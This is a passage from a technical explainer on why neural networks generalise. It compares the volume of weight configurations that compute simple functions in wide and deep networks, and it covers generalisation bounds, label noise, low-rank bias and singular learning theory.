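If every weight independently takes one of Q equally likely values, a random configuration matches the fixed weights with probability Q^(−wWD), so the target function has at least this volume. Buzaglo and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for a witness and a network of equal depth, as long as zero is an allowed value. The copying layers come from *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026). If 1 is also allowed, the witness with its copying layers is a deeper witness, and the same bound applies.

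With four values per weight, the small function in the example has a volume of at least 2⁻³²⁰⁰. A function that needs all 100 units in every layer, and whose only freedom is the order of the units, has about 2²⁰⁹⁹ configurations out of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰, a volume of about 2⁻⁷⁷⁹⁰¹. The small function is therefore more probable by a factor of at least 2⁷⁴⁷⁰⁰, and the gap widens if the network gets wider or deeper. The factor is at least 2³⁰⁸⁶⁰⁰ if we double the width and at least 2¹⁴⁹⁴⁰⁰ if we double the depth.

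### From volume to the number of training examples

Let p be the volume of the configurations that compute the target function. Guess and check needs about 1/p guesses on average to draw one of them, though it may stop earlier at another configuration that fits the training data. It effectively chooses from about 1/p candidates, all drawn independently of the data.

Call a candidate bad if its true risk is at least ε. A bad candidate classifies a random example correctly with probability at most 1 − ε, so it fits n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that any of the 1/p candidates is bad and still fits is therefore at most about e^(−εn)/p. To keep this chance below δ, we need

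n ≥ [ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)] / ε

Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem has 3 ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), mainly because the number of guesses is itself random. The volume matters only through its logarithm, so even a minute volume can be useful. For p = 2⁻³²⁰⁰, ln(1/p) is about 2,218, so with ε at 10% and δ at 1%, about 22,300 examples are enough. If we knew nothing about the witness and had to treat all 4⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ configurations as candidates, we would need about 555,000.

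Madhow and Wang reach the same conclusion by comparing volumes. Every configuration that computes the target also fits the training data, so V(fitting) is at least p. Averaged over training sets, V(bad and fitting) is at most e^(−εn). The expected share of fitting configurations that are bad is therefore at most e^(−εn)/p, which shrinks exponentially as the training set grows.

The PAC-Bayes bound in the first section depends on V(fitting), which is hard to measure in a large network, but a witness gives a lower limit for it. For the argument to hold, a random fitting network doesn't need to contain a copy of the witness. It may work in a completely different way, as long as it agrees with the witness on most inputs.

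### Two shapes with 40,000 weights

At a fixed total number of weights, the embedding gives different guarantees for wide and deep networks. Suppose the same witness, with four units per layer and at most four layers, fits into two networks of 40,000 weights each:

| | 100 units wide, 4 layers | 50 units wide, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the embedding fixes | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Cost at four values per weight | 3,200 bits | 6,400 bits |
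| Examples needed for 10% error | about 22,300 | about 44,500 |

Fixing 3,200 bits leaves a volume of at least 2⁻³²⁰⁰, so the wider network has the higher lower bound. In general, a fraction w/W of the weights is fixed, so the bound is highest for the widest network that still has enough layers for the witness.

This comparison is calculated from Buzaglo and colleagues' bound, and they do not report it themselves. The bound is only a lower limit on the volume, so it does not prove that the wider network gives the function a larger volume. For example, it counts only one position for the witness. Counting every other choice and order of units could reduce the bit count by up to about 106 in the wide network and 358 in the deep one. That would narrow the gap only slightly, but counting other configurations that compute the same function could change it more.

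Buzaglo and colleagues also study networks in which each unit multiplies its weighted sum by its own scale, as in some common forms of normalisation. Setting a spare unit's scale and bias to zero switches it off, so all the weights into and out of it can take any value. About w² + 2W numbers must then be fixed in each layer, instead of wW. In the example, the number of fixed bits falls to 1,728 for the wide network and 3,712 for the deep one, so the wide network keeps its advantage.

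They calculated how small a witness would have to be for the bound to match the actual test errors of two standard image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For ResNet18, with an error of 30%, the witness could have one eighth as many channels per layer and about 241,000 parameters. For ResNet50, with an error of 25%, it could have one twentieth as many channels and about 159,000 parameters. Nobody knows whether networks of that size can label ImageNet correctly, though the sizes are not absurdly small. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that ordinary training might fail to find such a network even if it exists.

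### Continuous weights

Under a continuous prior, exact copies of the witness have zero volume, so each fixed weight needs a range of acceptable values. This works only if the witness computes nearly the same function when all its weights shift slightly, a property that Madhow and Wang call structured stability.

Suppose shifting every weight of the witness by up to ρ changes its output by at most Lρ, and that we can tolerate a change of τ/2. Each weight can then vary over a range of about τ/(2L). If the weights are uniform between −M and M, each fixed weight shrinks the volume by a factor of about 4ML/τ, instead of the earlier factor of Q.

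A deep witness can be very sensitive to errors in its weights. A layer of w units with weights of up to M can multiply an error by as much as Mw. With M = 2 and w = 4, an error can grow eightfold per layer, which is about 4,000-fold over four layers and 3 × 10¹⁴-fold over sixteen. In the worst case, each fixed weight then needs 12 extra binary digits of precision for four layers, or 48 for sixteen. Layers that only copy the signal are much less of a problem, because they add small errors without multiplying existing ones.

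The spare units also cause a problem, because with continuous weights their connections to the chosen units are never exactly zero, so some of their output would reach the witness. Madhow and Wang switch the spare units off by keeping the weights from chosen units to spare units close to zero and the biases of the spare units close to −M. The sums in the spare units are then negative, so their ReLU outputs are exactly zero and the weights leaving them are unconstrained. The number of constrained weights is still about wWD.

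For ReLU networks of any depth and training data without errors, Madhow and Wang prove that a random fitting network has an error of at most order

wdWD / n

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here "error" is the probability that the output misses the target by more than the tolerance τ. The extra factor d, compared with the discrete case, reflects the possible growth of errors through the witness's layers.

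The guarantee is much weaker for continuous weights. An example is the witness with four units in each of four layers, embedded in the network of width 100 and depth 4, with seven inputs between −1 and 1, M = 2 and τ = 0.1. In the formula, each constrained weight then contributes about 64 to ln(1/p), compared with 1.4 for weights with four values. A guarantee of 10% error takes about a million examples, before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

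Some deep constructions are much more stable than this. Madhow and Wang take a function that a very wide single layer of ReLU units can represent and approximate it by a sum of r units. A narrow network with r layers then computes the sum, adding one unit's contribution per layer. Every layer also carries a fresh copy of the input, so errors don't compound. The sensitivity grows only in proportion to r, so the number of bits of precision needed per weight grows with the logarithm of r.

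An earlier result by Buzaglo and colleagues covers continuous weights, but only for networks with one hidden layer. It uses a margin instead of a tolerance. The margin is the smallest angle between any training input and the boundary where a unit of the witness switches. When they measured this margin on Gaussian data, it was close to the precision of the computer's arithmetic, and the guarantee was no better than the one for discrete weights.

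### Wrong labels in the training data

If some training labels are wrong, a witness for the true function no longer fits the training data, so its volume is no longer a lower bound on V(fitting). The proof then needs a larger witness that computes the true function and also memorises the wrong labels.

Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, build a witness for networks with weights of 0 or 1 and units that output 0 or 1. The first part of the witness computes the true function. The second part outputs 1 on the training examples with flipped labels and 0 on the rest. Two further layers reverse the first part's answer wherever the second part outputs 1. If a share r of n labels is flipped, the second part needs about n × H(r) weights, where H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r). For 10,000 examples with 10% flipped, this is about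 4,700 weights, close to the minimum number of bits needed to record which labels are wrong.

If the flips are independent of the inputs, a random fitting network's error on new, equally noisy data provably approaches 2r(1 − r), where r is the fraction of labels flipped. With 10% of labels flipped, the error is 18%, while the best possible is 10%. Measured against the true labels, the random network is wrong about 10% of the time, roughly the same error rate as the training labels. Theorists call this tempered overfitting, because memorising the noise makes the predictions worse but does not ruin them. If the flips depend on the inputs, the proven upper limit on the error is weaker, at about 28%.

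The theorem needs at least 16 layers and a width that grows faster than n^(3/4), which Harel and colleagues acknowledge may be impractical for real datasets. The number of units must also be much smaller than n. If we ignore constants and use the smallest width allowed, the leftover term in the 28% limit falls below one half only at around 10¹² examples.

Deeper networks can memorise data with fewer weights, but this doesn't make a memorising solution more probable. Harel and colleagues note that shallow networks need about n weights to memorise n arbitrary points, while a network with √n layers needs only about √n. But each weight in the deeper network needs many binary digits, as in the VC dimension proof, so the total number of bits grows faster than n.

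Madhow and Wang allow an adversary to change m labels in a ReLU network with continuous weights. The order of their bound becomes

W(wD + m)d / n

The memorising part of their witness handles about m/D of the wrong labels in each layer, so the bound can now be better for the deeper network. For the two networks with 40,000 weights, W(wD + m) is 1,600 + 100m for the wide one and 3,200 + 50m for the deep one. These values are equal at 32 wrong labels, and the deep network has the better bound when there are more. The crossing point depends on constants that the formula leaves out.

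If a fixed share r of the labels is wrong, the error bound for a network of width W is at least of order W × r. For a network 100 units wide with 1% of its labels wrong, the bound is about 1, which guarantees nothing. Harel and colleagues' result is much tighter where it applies.

### When no small network is perfect

Real tasks may have no small witness that is right on every input. In *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy extend the argument to witnesses that make some mistakes. They also replace the strict rule of guess and check with a Gibbs posterior, which makes a configuration exponentially less likely as its training error rises but never rules it out.

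They define C(ε) as the size of the smallest network with a true risk of at most ε. A larger witness makes fewer mistakes but has a smaller volume. In talk slides on the paper, Dziugaite and Roy give a simplified bound in which the error is at most the smallest value, over all ε, of

ε + constant × √(ε × C(ε) / n)

If C(ε) grows like 1/ε^k, the error bound falls like n^(−1/(k+1)). Reducing the bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data for k = 1 and ten thousand times as much for k = 3. Dziugaite and Roy also argue that if the error of trained networks falls more slowly than this rate for some k, then C(ε) must grow faster than 1/ε^k. This assumes that trained networks do at least as well as the bound for random ones. On that assumption, they use published scaling curves as evidence that standard benchmarks need large witnesses.

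Madhow and Wang prove a similar result for functions that no ReLU network can match everywhere, such as one that jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary. Two units can replace the jump with a steep ramp, which is wrong only on a thin strip of inputs. If the strip becomes thin enough as the training set grows, networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data still generalise, with an error of order WD/n.

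A narrow witness can also represent only a limited set of functions. If its first layer has four units, its output can depend on only four weighted sums of the inputs. This severely restricts a fully connected network that takes whole images. Buzaglo and colleagues reply that many real datasets vary in relatively few directions. They also argue that the restriction matters less for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image, because a colour image has only three input channels.

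### Depth separation

The comparison at 40,000 weights assumed that both networks could use the same witness. However, some functions that a deep network can compute with a few units per layer need a vastly larger shallow network, which theorists call depth separation.

The folding construction from the previous section gives an extreme example. With one input and real-valued weights, 16 layers of four units can fold a line into 4¹⁶ pieces, or about 4.3 billion. A layer of W units can multiply the number of pieces by at most W + 1, so four layers of 100 units can produce at most 101⁴ pieces, or about 104 million. A four-layer network would need at least 255 units per layer to compute the same function. The 100-unit, 4-layer network therefore cannot compute it, while the 50-unit, 16-layer network is large enough to contain the four-unit solution. If the correct label alternated from one piece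 to the next, the wide network would mislabel almost half of the line.

The wide shape can lose its advantage long before this point. Embedding a witness with 16 layers of four units fixes 3,200 weights in the deep network. If the wide network needs a four-layer witness with w′ units per layer, the embedding fixes 400 × w′ weights. The wide shape therefore has the better bound only if w′ is less than 8. For example, the deep network has the better bound for a target that needs 4 units per layer at depth 16 but 10 at depth 4.

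It is an open question how often real targets are like this. Hanin and Rolnick found that random deep networks rarely produce functions with close to the maximum number of pieces, but real targets may not resemble the functions that random networks produce. Buzaglo and colleagues note that narrow networks need depth to represent complex functions, and suggest that this may be another reason deep architectures are useful.

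### Guarantees that weaken as the network grows

The embedding argument explains why a large network need not generalise terribly, but not why a larger one would generalise better. For a given witness, wWD grows with both width and depth, so doubling either one doubles the number of examples the bound requires. Adding scales to the units slows this growth but does not remove it.

The reason may be that the bound ignores many of the configurations that compute the target. The real volume could then shrink more slowly than the bound, or not at all. But Alexander and colleagues' theorem that very wide networks fail under guess and check (covered in a later section) suggests that at least some of the shrinkage with width is real.

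The argument also lacks an upper limit on the volume of bad functions. Consider two functions that fit the training data, a good one with a four-unit witness and a bad one that needs eight units per layer. In the 100-unit, 4-layer network, their volumes are at least 2⁻³²⁰⁰ and 2⁻⁶⁴⁰⁰. If these lower limits were close to the true volumes, the good function would be far more probable, and enlarging the network in either direction would increase its advantage. However, the bad function could have many configurations that the embedding misses. The theorems do prove that functions with high error are unlikely to fit a large enough training set, whatever their volumes.

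In some models, the guarantee does not weaken with size. Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, studies random trees of AND and OR gates whose leaves are input variables or their negations. If the smallest tree that computes a function of k variables has G gates, a large random tree computes that function with probability at least

¼ × (1 / 8k)^G

The size of the random tree does not appear in this limit. Pakman and colleagues point out that Berchenko then reasons in the same way as Buzaglo and colleagues. Guess and check needs at most about 4 × (8k)^G guesses, so it tries too few bad trees for one to be likely to fit a large training set.

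For black-and-white images of 784 pixels and a million training examples, Berchenko estimates that the target could need on the order of 350,000 gates. This estimate leaves out a constant that depends on the accuracy we want. For 90% accuracy, the inequality in the proof allows about 12,000 gates. A function that needs that many gates is still complicated, and the random trees can be as large as we like.

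### Different mechanisms in wide and deep networks

The same embedding works for width and depth, but Berchenko argues that they make random networks simple in different ways. The output of a very wide network is a sum of many small random contributions, so by the central limit theorem, its values on any set of inputs approximately follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Under suitable conditions, the resulting functions are smooth.

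In a deep and narrow network, the signal can lose all information about the input. Berchenko's example is a ReLU network with no biases and Gaussian weights. If every unit in one layer outputs zero, all later layers output zero too. For a given input, each unit has an even chance of being off, so a layer of w units switches off completely with probability 2⁻ʷ. With four units per layer, the chance that at least one of 16 layers switches off is about 64%. With 50 units per layer, it is about one in 70 trillion. This effect can therefore dominate in very narrow networks, but it almost never occurs in the 50-unit network from the earlier comparison.

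Berchenko proves a related result for other activation functions. If the weights are small enough, signals that start close to zero shrink towards zero from layer to layer, whatever the width. With biases, the signal may settle into a random pattern instead of zero, but it can still lose its dependence on the input.

A preference for constant functions doesn't by itself explain generalisation, because a constant function cannot fit training data that contain both labels. Berchenko acknowledges that the convergence theorem does not address learning, and adds a separate theorem about deep networks that fit their data. In these networks, the output for a new input is likely to match that of one of the training examples, and more similar examples are more likely to be the match. This is a simple and often sensible way to generalise, but the theorem assumes that there are fewer examples than input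 dimensions, that the examples are all at right angles to one another, and that many of the early layers act linearly on them.

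## The case that depth favours simple functions

A network's layers multiply one another, and a product is close to zero when any of its factors is. Multiplying more random factors therefore makes values near zero more common. Several theorists argue that this biases deep networks towards simple functions, and Alexander and colleagues prove that in one setting the bias is strong enough for guess and check to work.

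### A chain of weights

A network with one input, one unit per layer, no biases and no nonlinear activation multiplies its input by w₁ × w₂ × … × w_L, so its function depends only on this product. If we draw each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, we can calculate how often the product lands within ε = 0.01 of a target value.

For the target 0 and a single weight, the weight must fall in an interval of length 0.02 out of a range of length 2, which has probability 0.01. With two weights, let u be the size of the first. If u is at most ε, any second weight will do. Otherwise the second weight can be no larger than ε/u in size, which has probability ε/u. Averaging over u gives

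ε + ∫ (ε/u) du = ε [1 + ln(1/ε)]

where the integral runs from ε to 1. For ε = 0.01 this is 0.056. Repeating the step adds one term for each further weight:

ε [1 + ln(1/ε) + ln(1/ε)²/2! + … + ln(1/ε)^(L−1)/(L−1)!]

With three weights, the volume is 0.01 × (1 + 4.605 + 10.604), or 0.162.

A target t above zero is harder to reach, because every weight must be at least t in size. With two weights, the product is spread evenly between −u and u, so its density there is 1/(2u). Averaging over u from t to 1 gives a density of ½ ln(1/t) at the target. With L weights the density is

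½ ln(1/t)^(L−1) / (L−1)!

and multiplying it by the length of the interval, 0.02, gives the volume.

| Weights in the chain | Within 0.01 of 0 | Within 0.01 of 0.25 | Within 0.01 of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.162 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

Going from L to L + 1 weights multiplies the density at t by ln(1/t)/L. At t = 0.5 this factor is always below one, so each added weight lowers the density. At t = 0.25 it is above one only when L = 1, so adding a second weight raises the density and each weight after that lowers it.

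Some of the pattern comes from the prior, since weights between −1 and 1 tend to shrink the signal. If we draw them between −√3 and √3 instead, the product has the same variance at every length. As the product gets longer, the volume near 0 grows from 0.006 to 0.022 to 0.052, while the volume near 0.5 stays between 0.005 and 0.006. Rescaling therefore removes most of the loss near 0.5 but not the gain near 0.

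These volumes can also change the share of fitting configurations that generalise. Suppose a network passes each of two inputs through its own chain and adds the results. It has one training example, with both inputs equal to 1 and a target output of 0.5. The multipliers (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25) both fit the example, but the first pair ignores the second input. With one weight per chain, the regions within 0.01 of each pair have equal volume. With two weights per chain, the first region has volume 0.056 × 0.007 and the second has volume 0.014 × 0.014, so the odds are about 2 to 1 in favour of ignoring an input. With three, they are about 4 to 1. Under the variance-preserving prior, the odds are 1.9 to 1 with two weights per chain and 3.5 to 1 with three. Depth therefore improves generalisation here if the true function ignores the second input, and worsens it if the function uses both equally.

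Width weakens the effect. If the network adds the products of two chains of two weights that start from the same input, the volume near 0 falls from 0.056 to about 0.020, because the products must either both be small or cancel each other.

### Products of random matrices

In a wider linear network, each layer is a matrix, and the network computes the product of these matrices. A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The output of a rank-one matrix depends only on a single weighted sum of its inputs, so it is one of the simplest linear functions a network can compute.

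Products of random matrices approach rank one as they get longer, and for 2 × 2 matrices we can work out how fast. If every entry has a Gaussian distribution with variance ½, each matrix multiplies the length of any fixed vector by a random factor with a geometric mean of 0.75, and multiplies areas by a random factor with a geometric mean of 0.28. In a long product, the largest singular value shrinks at the same rate as lengths, and the two singular values multiplied together shrink at the same rate as areas. The second singular value therefore shrinks by a typical factor of 0.28/0.75, or 0.37, per layer. That is half of 0.75, so the second singular value roughly halves relative to the first with each layer. After ten layers, it is typically about a thousandth of the first, although the ratio varies a great deal between draws.

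Newman (1986), in *The distribution of Lyapunov exponents*, worked out these rates exactly for Gaussian matrices of any size. For N × N matrices with entries of variance 1/N, the logarithm of the k-th singular value changes per layer by an average of

½ [ln(2/N) + ψ((N − k + 1)/2)]

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For N = 2, the difference between the first two rates is ½[ψ(1) − ψ(½)] = ln 2, which is the halving above. For large N, it is only about 1/(2N). At width 100, the second singular value would take roughly 140 layers to halve relative to the first.

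Newman's rates describe infinitely long products, but *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products* (Hanin and Paouris, 2020) proves that they also apply to finite ones. For width N and depth L well above N ln N, the largest singular value is very likely to exceed the second largest by a factor of at least e^(cL/N), where c is a constant. The ratio of depth to width therefore matters more than depth alone.

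A product of weight matrices can shrink many directions relative to the largest long before it is close to rank one. Hanin and Paouris show that if we square the singular values and take the L-th root, where L is the depth, the results spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 when depth and width are both large. From this we can estimate that a network of width 100 stretches about 13 directions at least half as much as the most stretched one at depth 10, and only one or two at depth 100. At the same width, the second singular value typically needs about 900 layers to fall to 1% of the first, so the prior gives nearly all its volume to matrices close to rank one only when the network is many times deeper than it is wide.

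### When guess and check succeeds

Alexander and colleagues use this collapse to prove that depth can make guess and check generalise. In their matrix sensing task, the network must recover an unknown matrix from a few measurements, each a known weighted sum of the matrix's entries. Many matrices fit these measurements, and the generalisation error measures how far a fitting matrix's predictions are from the true values of the unmeasured sums.

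Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The network is linear.
- The unknown matrix has rank one and an overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of 1.
- The measurements roughly preserve the size of every matrix of rank two or less.
- The prior is Gaussian, with the weights rescaled after each draw so that the network's matrix also has size 1.

Under these conditions, the probability that a configuration fitting the training data generalises badly is at most of order 1/d, where d is the depth. A configuration generalises badly if its generalisation error exceeds a fixed multiple of the allowed training error.

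The proof begins with the middle layers, whose product is close to rank one except with a probability that falls exponentially with depth. The first and last layers could undo this by nearly cancelling the product's dominant direction, but this is unlikely. If a rank-one matrix fits the measurements of a rank-one target, the difference between the two has rank at most two, and a large difference of such low rank would make their measurements differ. A nearly rank-one matrix that fits must therefore be close to the target.

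The last step is to show that fitting configurations don't become rare as quickly as bad ones, because otherwise the rarity of the bad ones would prove nothing. Alexander and colleagues show this by symmetry. The prior is symmetric across all rank-one matrices of size 1, so the volume of the region around any one of them does not vanish as depth increases.

The 1/d rate probably understates how fast the failures disappear. It comes from a step that allows the outer layers to shrink the surviving direction to 1/d of its size. A smaller cutoff, such as 1/d², would give a faster rate but a larger error, which the exponential collapse would still outweigh. However, the proof applies only to very deep networks. With five units per layer, its bound on the distance from rank one exceeds the size of the matrix itself until the network has roughly 900 layers.

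The experiments show an improvement much sooner. Alexander and colleagues used 5 × 5 matrices, networks with five units per layer and depths from 2 to 10. They gave each network 15 measurements, which leave ten of the matrix's 25 dimensions undetermined. For each setting they drew a billion configurations, kept those with a training error below 0.0035, and averaged their generalisation errors. They repeated this with eight random seeds. Guess and check improved with depth until it came close to gradient descent, both in linear networks and in networks with tanh or leaky ReLU units. (Leaky ReLU shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero.)

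The fits were approximate. The error threshold was about a tenth of the average training error from always predicting zero, which is about 0.04 in this task. The trend also appeared with uniform weights, with a rank-two target and without the rescaling, so it did not depend on the theorem's exact assumptions. Alexander and colleagues could not run the experiment with ordinary ReLU units, because these set so many matrix entries to zero that configurations that fit became too rare to find. They also prove that width has the opposite effect (see the next section).

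### Low rank in nonlinear networks

A nonlinear network has no single matrix whose rank we can measure. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, looked instead at the values in the last hidden layer. They fed 256 random inputs through each network and recorded how similar these values were for every pair of inputs. They then measured the effective rank of the resulting table, which is the entropy of its singular values after rescaling them to add up to one:

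−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If two singular values are equal and the rest are zero, this gives 0.69. If the second is a thousandth of the first, it gives less than 0.01.

Huh and colleagues drew 4,096 random weight configurations at each of several depths from 1 to 16 layers, with 32 units per layer. The effective rank fell with depth in both linear and ReLU networks, whether the weights were Gaussian or uniform. They conjecture that a larger proportion of a deeper network's weight space gives low-rank representations of the data, and that this is why training tends to find them. This matches the matrix results for linear networks, but for nonlinear networks the evidence is experimental.

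They also trained random networks to zero training error on a task whose true rank they knew. The effective rank moved towards the true value during training, but deeper networks still ended at lower ranks. Networks with 4 or 8 layers did better on held-out data than those with 1, 2 or 16, so a network can be too deep even when the target has low rank.

In another experiment, Huh and colleagues replaced layers with products of several linear layers. This added depth without changing which functions the network could compute, and improved test accuracy on CIFAR10 and ImageNet. It tests the effect of depth more cleanly than adding nonlinear layers does, but they trained the networks by gradient descent, so the improvement could come partly from the optimiser.

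Low rank and simplicity are different properties. Huh and colleagues claim simplicity only for the representations, not for the functions. The distinction matters because a network with only one input can still compute a function with 512 linear pieces, as in the folding construction described earlier.

Studies of weight decay reach a similar conclusion by another route. Weight decay is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights during training. To build a matrix with singular values s₁, s₂, … from L linear layers, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is

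L × (s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + …)

If a rank-one matrix and a rank-two matrix with two equal nonzero singular values both have Frobenius norm 1, they have the same penalty in a one-layer network. With two layers, the rank-two matrix's penalty is 1.41 times as large as the rank-one matrix's. The ratio is 1.87 with ten layers and approaches 2 as depth grows, because the penalty approaches the number of nonzero singular values.

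*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) extends this to nonlinear networks, using a definition of rank for piecewise linear functions. It also finds that a suitable finite depth can approximately recover the true function's rank. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) proves a bias towards low rank in linear residual networks, whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it, and a related bias in some nonlinear ones. Weight decay favours the same configurations as a Gaussian prior, because the prior's density is highest where the sum of squared weights is smallest. However, the most probable configuration need not lie in the region with the most volume, so these results do not prove the claim about volume.

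### Fitting the data more often

Greater depth can also increase the volume of weights that fit the training data without improving predictions on new data. Hanin and Zlokapa (2022) solved one such case exactly in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*. Their networks are linear and have one output, so each computes a weighted sum of its inputs, θ · x. This linear map has rank one at any depth, so a preference for low rank cannot improve predictions.

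If there are fewer training examples than inputs, the examples fix θ in some directions and leave it free in the others. Hanin and Zlokapa prove that in the free directions, a draw from the posterior points in a completely random direction. Depth affects only how far it goes. When depth, width and the number of examples are all large and the width is the largest, the result depends on one quantity, the effective depth:

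depth × number of examples / width

Suppose the training data suggest that the variance in each free direction should be four times the prior variance. At an effective depth near zero, the posterior variance stays at the prior value. It rises to 2.2 times that value at an effective depth of 1, and to about 3.6 times at a depth of 10.

Deep priors can adapt in this way because multiplying many random factors spreads the overall scale of θ over a wide range, so some of the volume lies near whatever scale fits the data. With a fixed, variance-preserving prior, Hanin and Zlokapa find that very deep networks have the highest Bayesian evidence, the counterpart of the fitting volume for exact real-valued data. If the width grows in proportion to the number of examples, the evidence for a network of fixed depth is exponentially smaller. They describe this as a principled reason to prefer depth.

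The reason concerns the fitting volume more than the accuracy of a random draw. At every depth, the average prediction is the same. It follows the data where they fix θ and is zero in the free directions. A single draw from the posterior adds a random component in the free directions, which increases its squared error on average. If the true θ has the scale the data suggest, a draw from a very deep network has about twice the squared error of the average prediction. A draw from a shallow network would do better if its prior happened to assume a smaller scale. Choosing the weight variance to suit the data would give a shallow network the same posterior as a very deep one.

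### The learning coefficient

All the volumes in this section depend on the tolerance. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded, describes how quickly they shrink as the tolerance gets smaller. Let V(δ) be the volume of configurations whose expected loss is within δ of the lowest possible. For small δ and under certain smoothness conditions,

V(δ) ≈ C × δ^λ × ln(1/δ)^(m−1)

Here λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. If all d parameters matter independently, λ is d/2. Redundant parameters make λ smaller, so the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance falls. With n training examples, the relevant tolerance is about 1/n, so configurations with the lowest λ increasingly dominate the posterior as n grows.

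The chain of weights shows that depth can affect volume without changing the learning coefficient. With squared loss, δ is ε², so a volume proportional to ε has λ = ½. Near the target 0.5, the volume is proportional to ε at every depth. Near 0, it is roughly ε × ln(1/ε)^(L−1)/(L−1)!. Both targets therefore have the same learning coefficient, and depth changes only the multiplicity at zero, which rises from 1 to L. Yet at a tolerance of 0.01 and a depth of three, the volume near 0 is almost 70 times the volume near 0.5.

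*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* makes a related criticism using a network with 128 tanh units and 256 weights, trained to output zero everywhere. Setting the 128 outgoing weights to zero achieves this whatever the incoming weights are, and the learning coefficient λ is 64. At any realistic number of examples, though, the volume shrinks much more slowly than λ predicts. The network's function is a sum of increasingly wiggly components whose sizes fall off exponentially, and at a moderate tolerance only the first few matter. The essay estimates that the data set would have to be astronomically large before the measured rate reached 64. Near-redundancy can therefore largely determine the volume in practice, even though it has no effect on λ in the limit.

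A second criticism is that a low learning coefficient need not mean a simple function. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* gives the example of a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials of degree four. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. The essay argues that this model favours complicated polynomials over simple ones.

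The formula for the chain gives a different answer. If the tolerance applies to the whole polynomial, each of the five coefficients adds ½ to λ, so every target has λ = 5/2. The logarithm is raised to the power 10 for the zero polynomial but only 6 for x⁴, so the zero polynomial has the larger volume at small tolerances.

The essay's general point still holds, because the preference comes from how the weights produce the function. If a network multiplied its input by 1 − w₁w₂…w_L, a deep chain would favour the multiplier 1 as strongly as the original favours 0. Daniel Murfet replied to the essay that the learning coefficient measures how hard a function is to represent in a particular model, and was never meant to measure complexity independently of the model. His reply defends the theory's definition but leaves open whether the functions that deep networks represent easily are the ones that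 fit real data.

### Targets that need every layer

For a target that uses all of a deep network's layers, extra depth can reduce the volume sharply. Li and Saad (2017), in *Exploring the Function Space of Deep-Learning Machines*, measured the volume around a reference network with random weights. Their units output 1 or −1, depending on the sign of their input. If the reference and a perturbed copy agree to a degree q in one layer (1 for complete agreement, 0 for none beyond chance), in the next layer they agree to a degree of

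(2/π) arcsin(q √(1 − η²))

where η is the strength of the perturbation to that layer's weights. Starting from identical inputs with η = 0.1, the two networks disagree on 3% of outputs after one layer, 12% after two, 23% after three and 32% after four.

To keep the disagreement at 12%, a single layer can tolerate η = 0.36, but two layers can tolerate only 0.1 each. Every weight in the deeper network must be closer to its reference value, and there are twice as many weights. The two cases have different targets, because each reference network has the depth under study. But random deep networks of this kind compute complicated functions, and such functions have little volume.

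Li and Saad also studied a much simpler target, a network in which each unit takes the majority vote of three units in the previous layer and the reference weights are all 1. If most of the inputs are 1, the network's outputs all become 1 after enough layers. Flipping the signs of 10% of the weights changes only about 6% of the outputs, even in an extremely deep network, because later layers correct most of the errors from earlier ones. The network can correct errors this way until one weight in six is wrong.

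Gradient descent shows the same dependence on the target. When Huh and colleagues trained ReLU networks on linear tasks of ranks up to 64, the shallow networks fitted the data perfectly, but the deep ones had trouble with the high-rank tasks. Huh and colleagues tried a wide range of training settings but could not rule out that the deep networks were simply hard to train. In the rank-two experiment by Alexander and colleagues, gradient descent did worse at larger depths, where it found matrices with a lower effective rank than the target.

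Depth therefore helps only if the target function is simple in the particular way that depth favours. Nobody has established that image classification is simple in this way, and in some guess-and-check experiments on images, covered later, depth made generalisation worse.

### Ordered and chaotic networks

The scale of the weights can also remove the preference for simple functions. In a network of tanh units without biases, let each weight have variance σ²/N, where N is the number of inputs to its layer. A weak signal then grows or shrinks by a factor of about σ in each layer. In the ordered regime, where σ is below 1, all signals die away and different inputs end up with nearly the same internal values. In the chaotic regime, where σ is above 1, signals keep their strength and small differences between inputs grow.

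Units that output only 1 or −1 behave like tanh units with extremely large weights, so they show chaos at its strongest. According to Li and Saad's formula, with unperturbed weights, two inputs that differ in 1% of their entries produce hidden layers that differ in 6% of their units after one layer, 16% after two and 26% after three. After enough layers, the network responds to two similar inputs as if they were unrelated. Raghu and colleagues' "hard-tanh" networks, in which the number of labellings grew exponentially with depth, also had large weights.

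Mingard measured how this changes the prior over functions with Boolean inputs. In the bound from the first section, the volume of a function falls with its complexity K roughly as 2^(−aK). In the ordered regime, a is about 1, and increasing the variance of the initial weights lowers it. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so when a is 1, the two effects cancel, and simple and complicated functions have similar total volumes. When a is ½, the functions of complexity 100 together have about 2⁴⁰ times the volume of those of complexity 20. Random networks then almost always compute complicated functions, which is why they generalise poorly.

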